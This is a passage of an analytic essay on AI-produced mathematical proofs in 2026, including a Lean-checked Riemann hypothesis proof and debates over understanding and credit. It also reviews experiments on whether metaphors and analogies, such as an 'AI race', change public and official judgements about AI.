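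Newport doubts that the companies will choose restraint, so he wants outside intervention. Anthropic's plans suggest that a common rule would matter. It will wait two weeks on its own before a new model helps build the next, but it wants the law to impose a much longer wait on everyone. A company can probably keep AI as a tool for longer only if its competitors do the same.

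## AI proofs and mathematical understanding

If AI is a tool for thought, its users should come to understand more. Mathematics became a good place to test this in 2026, when AI produced hundreds of new results before anyone could explain most of them.

William Thurston, an American geometer, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He described people new to computers who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for it, because what they wanted was understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map (the four colour theorem), using a computer to check more cases than a person could. Thurston thought that critics uneasy about this proof likewise wanted one they could understand, though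 they mostly believed the result.

Thurston had a personal stake in the question, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. A year earlier, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained that he announced a "grand insight" about geometry without fully publishing the proof. Their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* answered that understanding comes at many levels, and that a mathematician as powerful as Thurston should be careful about judging other people's needs by his own. Unlike his insight, which came without a complete proof, the AI proofs of 2026 were often complete but hard to learn from.

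### The proofs of autumn 2026

In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of a $1 million prize problem. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

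Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes are spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates that number by about 38,000. The hypothesis is essentially that the formula's error for primes below x never grows much faster than √x, which is a million when x is a trillion. Alpöge had guided Claude through months of work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), citing Quanta Magazine, contrasts this with OpenAI's use of single prompts.

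Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of code and a four-page note, but no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the figure was about 60,000. He expected most of it to prove unnecessary. Five days after the release, a rewritten version had about 76,000 lines of code. At 50 lines a page and ten pages a day, the original would take about 95 years to read and the rewrite about five months.

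### What a proof checker establishes

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification answered four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

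1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one?
4. Could it be exploiting a bug in Lean?

Computers did most of the work in three of the checks on the Lean proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools compared the theorem with the official statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) published the results of such checks within hours in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein (2026) posted the scripts for his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* so that anyone could repeat them.

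Answering question 1 takes a mathematician. The hypothesis concerns the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. The function has no finite value at the input 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value at every input, so it had automatically assigned one. If that value had been zero, the hypothesis as first written in Lean would have been false for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. Fukui recounts that mathematicians noticed this years before Alpöge's proof, worked out that the value was about −0.98, and later excluded the input 1 explicitly.

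Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also describes finding a gap in his own work by using Lean. He had written a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted it and suggested that he put it into Lean. One step required that a certain expression never be a square number, but he had shown only that it was not the square of a polynomial. These claims are different, because t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. In Lean, he had to state the missing claim as an assumption, and he then saw that his paper didn't prove it.

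A checker can therefore establish that a theorem is true and show what it depends on, but a reader may still have no idea why it is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to *Bernhard Riemann* (2026), the mathematician André Weil said that he had hoped to prove the hypothesis when he was young, and later to read and understand a proof, but by 1991 would have been content to learn that one existed. Mathematicians learned on 21 November that a proof existed.

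*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Andrew Wiles's later proof important. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. They value proofs partly because readers can check them for themselves. Alpöge's code meets part of that standard, since anyone with enough computing power can check it without trusting him, but it doesn't give people an argument they can grasp and share. Whether people can extract its ideas matters more than whether it is called a proof.

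### What mathematicians have learned from it

They started within days. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, though it rested on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. By the end of the month, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gave the whole argument in about 700 pages without relying on the Lean code. In one reading of Babel, the tower is a system its own builders cannot follow. The early code resembled that tower, but it became much easier to follow in ten days.

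Liu's introduction makes the main idea fairly clear. Let R be the amount by which a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x exceeds its expected value. If the zeta function had a nontrivial zero off the critical line, R would sometimes be much larger than 1/√x. Showing that R never gets that large would therefore rule out such a zero.

The proof does this by estimating one quantity in two ways. The quantity is a kind of volume, and it comes from passing highly symmetric functions through a chain of m transformations called theta lifts. Leaving out scale factors and one tiny correction, the volume (on a logarithmic scale) is at most A − mR + L and at least A − 3L − 2I, where L and I are error terms. The lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one, so

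A − 3L − 2I ≤ A − mR + L

and therefore

R ≤ (4L + 2I) / m

The chain has about √x steps and the errors stay comparatively small, so R is at most about 1/√x. That rules out zeros on one side of the critical line. A symmetry of the zeta function rules them out on the other, as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains.

The division by m comes from an older idea. If a polynomial of degree d has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then mN is at most d, so N is at most d/m. Sergei Stepanov used this kind of argument to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge set out to adapt it. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, so Alpöge uses the chain of theta lifts instead. Fukui notes that Alpöge credits Claude with choosing √x as the chain's length.

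Someone who follows this outline can also work out what would happen if the chain's length changed but the errors stayed equally small. A chain of x^(1/3) steps would give only the weaker bound of 1/x^(1/3). A chain much longer than √x would give a bound too strong to be true, because the known zeros on the line push R up to about 1/√x again and again. The errors must therefore grow if the chain gets much longer. Being able to work this out is closer to what Thurston meant by understanding, although the outline does not explain why the errors stay small at √x, which is the subject of most of Liu's 700 pages.

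On 29 November Liu and AxiomMath independently released proofs that extend the method to another family of zeta functions. But Liu used models from OpenAI and Anthropic for drafting, reasoning and checking, so the speed of the work doesn't show how much any person has understood. Many people do want to understand the Riemann hypothesis proof. Three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to produce a readable proof, and on 1 December hundreds filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the result, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

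### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it appeared a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest problems. The medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

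第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains why 25 Fields medallists issued a joint warning. A famous problem is a landmark, and solving it has usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then simplify until students can learn it. The medallists call solving problems a tool and a proxy for understanding, so a company that aims only to solve a problem may get the answer without finding a new idea. They also say that companies have announced some results too hastily to write them up properly or cite earlier work. They worry about students too, who develop their abilities by struggling with problems.

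The complaint about proxies has the same form as the King Midas problem. The medallists fear that companies will get the solved problems they asked for and lose what made those problems worth solving. Their fear is plausible, but the Riemann proof is a partial counterexample, since mathematicians started looking for its ideas as soon as they had the code. The harm to students would take years to appear. Kwon Hyunwoo, a doctoral student at Brown University, told the Korean outlet iNews24 that a model's single quick answer can deprive students of the chance to look at a problem in several ways.

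The declaration is better at diagnosing the problem than at proposing remedies. Park Han-woo, a social scientist at Yeungnam University, told iNews24 that he reads it as a call for researchers to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the results. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, wanted it to go further. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they publish. He thinks the medallists wasted a chance to change that. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, so there was support for a concrete proposal.

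Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in the same article that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully digested. He compares solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great skill and is now easy with satellite navigation. Nobody mourns the lost skill, but navigators needed it only to find their position. The comparison assumes that the answer to a famous problem matters most, whereas the medallists say that the ideas people develop on the way matter more.

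Nguyen is right about people who only need the answer. Gary Miller's 1976 method for testing whether a number is prime was guaranteed to work only if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge also proved that form, so the method is now guaranteed to work, and people can use it without reading the proof.

### New ideas in AI proofs

Some AI proofs also contain ideas that experts had missed. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations, assuming P and NP differ. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. If so, other researchers can study that construction and try it on other problems.

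People disagree about how new the Riemann proof is. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who warns that he is not a mathematician, compares the proof with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", named after a surprising move by the program AlphaGo in a 2016 Go match. The comparison matters because a long search may leave little to learn, whereas Go players studied AlphaGo's move.

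The proof draws on a great deal of existing number theory, and Zador reports that nobody has yet found a new kind of mathematics in it. But joining Stepanov's idea to chains of theta lifts was new. In March Terence Tao, one of the medallists, had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The proof fits the second description fairly well, although Tao had expected it to take decades.

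### Who gets the credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* Naming an author is useful because readers need somebody to answer questions and correct mistakes. Claude can answer questions about a proof, but a person has to take responsibility for it.

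The larger problem is that mathematicians give most credit to whoever proves a theorem first. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. AI was useful for checking the draft, but the race to be first had led to it being posted before it was finished.

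Tao wants to shift credit towards "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. Thurston had already complained that the emphasis on credit for theorems slowed progress. The case for change is stronger now because AI can supply first proofs in large numbers and people who explain them get little reward.

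### Untested hypotheses in other sciences

Other scientists report a similar backlog. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck.

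A backlog can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests all ten. With AI it has twenty ideas and tests twelve. Its backlog grows by eight a month, although it learns 20% more than before. Whether that is good depends on which twelve it picks. The scientists estimated their own savings, and Google sells AI, so records of completed experiments would be better evidence.

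A biologist who acts on an untested hypothesis may be relying on something false, but a checked theorem is true even if nobody understands it. Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding it an "understanding debt". A mathematician who uses an unexplained theorem mainly risks missing what they could learn from its proof.

### How to measure understanding

People's ability to use a proof's method on something new is a better sign of understanding than the number of solved problems or the length of a proof. Neither of those measures understanding, and a program can shorten a proof's code even if nobody has read it. Reviewers could count how many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had led, after two years, to a lecture course, a simpler proof or a paper that reused the method and not just the result.

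Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The players made better decisions and tried more new moves after superhuman programs appeared. However, the researchers used a Go program to score the moves, and mathematics has no comparable way of scoring an idea.

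An experiment could test more directly whether AI helps people understand a proof. Graduate students might spend a month studying the Riemann proof, randomly assigned either an AI tutor or only a written guide. All of them would then answer questions without AI, such as what a shorter chain would prove or how to adapt the method to another function. If the students with the tutor did better, AI would have helped them understand the proof. If they did better only while they could still consult the tutor, it would have made them more productive, which is useful but different from understanding.

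Mathematicians need to be able to judge what AI tells them, so the experiment could include several AI explanations of the proof, one of them with a plausible mistake, and ask the students to find it. This may also be fairer than testing them without AI, since mathematicians will usually have it at hand. Lean can reject a false proof, but it cannot detect when a plain-English explanation gives the wrong reason for a true theorem.

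## Whether analogies change people's judgements

People who compare AI to a bomb, a golem or a tower hope to change minds, and critics of these comparisons fear that they do. Abiri, for example, assumes in arguing against the arms race metaphor that talk of a race makes people more willing to give up regulation. The histories Matthijs Maas collected could not isolate a metaphor's effect, but experiments can come closer by giving two groups the same facts in different words.

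### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Of those who read about a beast, 74% mainly wanted more policing or harsher punishment, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mainly wanted social reforms, such as better schools.

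A second experiment, with 253 adults from an online panel, changed only one word of the report and produced a similar gap, 71% to 54%. But the words alone had no effect. When participants had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, they gave much the same answers whichever word they had been given.

The metaphor's position in the report also mattered. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group wanted to investigate the police or prisons before recommending anything. When it came in the last sentence, the gap disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. If that is right, a comparison in the headline of an article about AI should influence readers more than one in its closing line.

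Most participants said that the statistics had influenced them, and only 3% of the students mentioned the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. In two of the 2011 online experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans' answers differed from everyone else's by only 8.

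### The replication dispute

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the report on Addison contained other phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that suit both a beast and a virus. The earlier experiments also had no neutral version. Steen and colleagues wrote one that called crime a "problem", and versions without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked people about their policy preferences before giving them anything to read.

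None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so Steen and colleagues ran a fourth with 1,026. Reading about crime seemed to change opinions, whichever version people read. On a scale from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, the average among Dutch participants rose from 1.16 before the report to 1.44 after it. Some of that rise may have come from a change in the question, which was about large cities in general before the report and about the city in the report afterward.

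Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on how researchers classified neighbourhood watch programmes. People had rated these as a form of enforcement in 2011, but a new sample in 2014 saw them more as reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined their own new experiment with part of Steen and colleagues' fourth. Under the old classification, the virus group looked more inclined towards enforcement, the opposite of what they had predicted. Under the new classification, the beast group did, by 34.0% to 29.6%.

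Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication makes it easier for researchers to find the result they hoped for. But a separate group of people provided the new ratings, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed option. When 521 people chose between more police patrols and better schools, 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group.

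| Experiment | People compared | Beast group favouring enforcement | Virus group favouring enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, students, 2011 | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, one word changed, 2011 | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, fourth experiment, 2014 | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, combined and reclassified, 2015 | 876 | 34% | 30% |
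| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, two options only, 2015 | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The table leaves out people who gave no usable answer or who read the neutral version. It suggests that the metaphor has some effect, but much less than the first experiments found. In the experiment with two options, Republicans and Democrats differed by about 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors. The researchers' later data therefore did not support their earlier claim that a metaphor can matter more than party.

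*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) adds little support. It tested 115 people and found the predicted difference only after excluding the 26% who proposed reform and enforcement equally. It also used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and makes it easier to reach significance.

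If the true gap is about 4.4 points, as in the reclassified data, an experiment would need roughly 1,750 people per metaphor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. None of these experiments had nearly that many. Reviews that pool studies on many topics also find that metaphors persuade slightly better than literal wording on average, though the results vary widely.

The same seems true of other wording choices. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reanalyses existing reviews of experiments that compare two versions of a message. For each choice, it calculates an average effect and a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new experiment will probably fall. A choice that helps on average may still fail or backfire the next time. Campaigners should therefore test even a good comparison for superintelligence on their intended audience before relying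 on it.

### Describing AI as if it were human

People often write that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that such language makes readers overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on Americans between January and May 2026. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages taken from published articles. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each technology, the researchers wrote one version with human-like language and one without. After they excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 remained.

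The study measured 13 outcomes, including whom people blamed for harm, whether they feared losing control of AI, and whether they expected it to replace doctors and teachers. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not, and the results on safety testing were about 37 times more likely. These figures do not measure how far opinions moved.

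The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading. If the later questions were harder to answer optimistically, confidence would have fallen even if the reading had no effect. The comparison between human-like and plain wording avoids this problem, since both groups answered the same two sets of questions. The question about society was also the same each time, so the change in those answers is more convincing.

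The evidence was inconclusive on whether the warning made people more worried about losing control of AI, which is the main fear of many who issue such warnings. This may be the most interesting result for the debate over superintelligence, since people can apparently come to think worse of AI without accepting the argument that humans could lose control of it.

The warning text also compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons, but it made many other claims, so the experiment cannot show whether the comparison had any effect. To test that, researchers would need two versions of the same warning, one with the nuclear comparison and one without. They could test the Tower of Babel in the same way, by adding the story to an argument against concentrating power and comparing the responses of religious and non-religious readers.

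Hou and colleagues suggest that people respond more to what a text claims than to its style. Their experiment supports this for verbs such as "think", but a historical analogy is often part of the claim. Calling AI a new Manhattan Project, for instance, implies that a government can succeed with enough money and effort, whereas writing that a model "decides" something may add very little to the sentence.

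### Messages about a race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. In one part of the survey, they randomly assigned people to read different messages about competition with China. One message urged the United States to stay ahead, another warned of the dangers of an arms race, and a third appealed to common humanity. People then said how far they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

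The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that the messages mostly made little difference. The exception was the warning about the dangers, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. That figure appears to be a fall in average agreement on a scale, not the share of people who changed sides.

People who had not read the warning supported investing in military AI and cooperating with China about equally. Those who had read it were more likely to see the two as incompatible. So Americans may not automatically treat a race as a reason to refuse cooperation, which is what critics of the metaphor fear they do. The appeal to stay ahead may have had little effect because people already knew that argument, while the possible harm from a race was new to them.

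This experiment does not isolate the effect of the word "race", because the messages also contained different arguments. It also took place more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. People now know much more about AI and have heard far more about China, so the same messages might have a different effect today. Repeating the survey with the original messages, and adding a pair that differed only in the word "race", would help show whether the effect has changed and whether the word itself matters.

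More recent polling measures Americans' beliefs but not their reasons for them. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, though many were unsure.

The strongest public models are American, so many people may wrongly believe that the United States is behind, as many did during the missile gap. Correcting that belief might reduce support for a race more than avoiding the word "race" would. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of a sample how the two countries' models compare.

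### The public's own metaphors

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans for their own metaphors for how AI works. They recruited 12,933 people, about 1,000 a month over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the researchers sorted the groups into 20 main types.

The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%, and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. Genies, wizards and fortune tellers made up 4%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. Neither an arms race nor the Manhattan Project was among the 20 types, but this does not show that people reject those comparisons, because the question was about how AI works and neither would be a natural answer.

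To measure how human a metaphor made AI seem, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher". By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Warmth, which they scored by comparing the metaphors with lists of friendly and unfriendly words, rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Metaphors describing AI as a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while those describing it as a computer or search engine became less common.

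The metaphors also helped to predict how much people trusted AI. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date together explained about 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the types of metaphor raised this to about 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

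The result for gods is a problem for anyone who calls superintelligence godlike as a warning. Some people who gave that answer meant that AI knows everything, which may sound more like a recommendation. Cheng and colleagues caution that their data cannot show cause and effect. People who already trust AI may choose flattering metaphors, or using a helpful chatbot may give people both the trust and the metaphor.

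### Korea and the decisions on Vietnam

Officials influence AI policy much more than the average survey participant does, but researchers can rarely assign them a metaphor at random. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong instead used historical records to examine why President Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send large numbers of troops to the South. Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea in 1950, with Munich in 1938, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954.

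Sceptics thought that officials had made their choice for other reasons and used the analogies afterwards to justify it. Khong tested this by reading declassified papers and interviewing former officials, and found that officials had used the same analogies in private, when they had no public to persuade. This weakens the sceptics' case but does not refute it, because officials also need to persuade one another.

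In his stronger test, Khong asked which option each analogy favoured. He argued that an analogy can help officials define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a possible response, and then judge whether an option will work, whether it is right and what dangers it carries. If an analogy guided a decision, it should help explain the particular option officials chose, not only their general aim.

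Khong thought that the comparison with Korea explained both why Johnson intervened in Vietnam and why he rejected the much heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted. A wish to contain communism could explain only the intervention. The United States had saved South Korea, which suggested that intervention could work. But China had entered that war when American troops approached its border, so the comparison also suggested that Johnson should escalate slowly.

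This is good evidence because the analogy accounts for a detail that a broader explanation leaves out. It is less conclusive than an experiment, because Johnson also wanted to protect his domestic programme from a public argument about war, and that could have led him to the same cautious choice.

The episode also raises a doubt about Neustadt and May's advice to list likenesses and differences. George Ball, the under secretary of state, did much the same when he pointed out that the United States had fought in Korea with a United Nations mandate, and that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion. None of this was true of South Vietnam. His colleagues kept using the Korean comparison, so a good list is of limited use if decision-makers don't act on it.

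Nobody can yet apply Khong's full test to current AI policy, because most records of private White House discussions will stay closed for years. But researchers can already apply his question about details to decisions that governments have announced. If President Trump's comparison with the Manhattan Project had guided the design of the Genesis Mission, one would expect the mission to have a single goal, a commander with a large budget, and much secrecy. Instead, it is a broad grant programme.

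The comparison therefore probably did more to promote the Genesis Mission than to shape it. Putting the Department of Energy in charge fits the comparison, but the department's supercomputers were a good reason to choose it anyway.

American controls on chip exports are similarly ambiguous. They resemble controls on enriched uranium, but the United States also restricted exports of powerful computers during the Cold War. To show that the uranium comparison mattered, a historian would need to find a rule that officials took from nuclear policy and would probably not have adopted otherwise.

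### The effects of repetition

The experiments on crime and on human-like wording measured opinions soon after a single reading. But someone who follows the news may come across the phrase "AI race" hundreds of times. A small effect could build up over the years, or people could stop noticing the phrase.

Even a small effect can add up over many readings if it lasts. Suppose each reading of an analogy changes the minds of one in 200 people who have not already changed their view. If the changes last, about 39% will have changed their minds after 100 readings. If each change wears off before the next reading, the share will never exceed 0.5%. An experiment with a single reading would give the same result in both cases, and the effect would be too small for most studies to detect.

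Researchers also need to measure which comparisons people already encounter. This is difficult because one researcher may label as "conflict" what another calls "war" or "battle". Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, proposes a common list of 49 frames. He developed it by sorting 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database into themes and checking them against 82 studies of political language. War and race are separate frames, and an "arms race" combines them by adding an enemy to a contest of speed. The list also has a group for myths, with branches that would presumably include the Tower of Babel and King Midas.

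Stone suggests that a war frame may polarize debate and that a race frame may encourage hasty decisions, but his list does not test either claim. The list is based on English-language work. He recommends checking whether different people would classify the same passage the same way. The Manhattan Project would be a hard case, since one reader might classify it as a war and another as a construction project. Researchers should settle such cases before counting how often each frame appears.

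A year-long experiment could then test the effect of repetition directly. Participants would receive a weekly newsletter about AI, with the same facts in every version. One version would regularly refer to an arms race, another would use plain words such as "competition", and a third would use plain words but add an explicit argument for moving faster than China. The researchers would ask participants for their views on particular policies, such as compulsory safety tests or a treaty with China, before the first issue, during the year, and three months after the last issue.

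If about half of the participants supported a policy, the researchers would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4 percentage points. Since many participants would drop out during the year, the researchers might start with 5,000 in each group, or 15,000 in all. That would be expensive but realistic, since Cheng and colleagues recruited nearly 13,000. The study would measure only the effect of extra exposure, because all participants would still hear about the AI race elsewhere.

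A smaller experiment could test Khong's question on people who advise on AI policy. Two groups of legislative staff would read a briefing on an imaginary AI crisis, one with a historical analogy and the other with the same argument in plain words. They would then choose from several detailed options and explain their choice. The analogy would have guided the decision if it changed which options staff chose, and served only as a justification if both groups chose the same options but staff cited it in their explanations.
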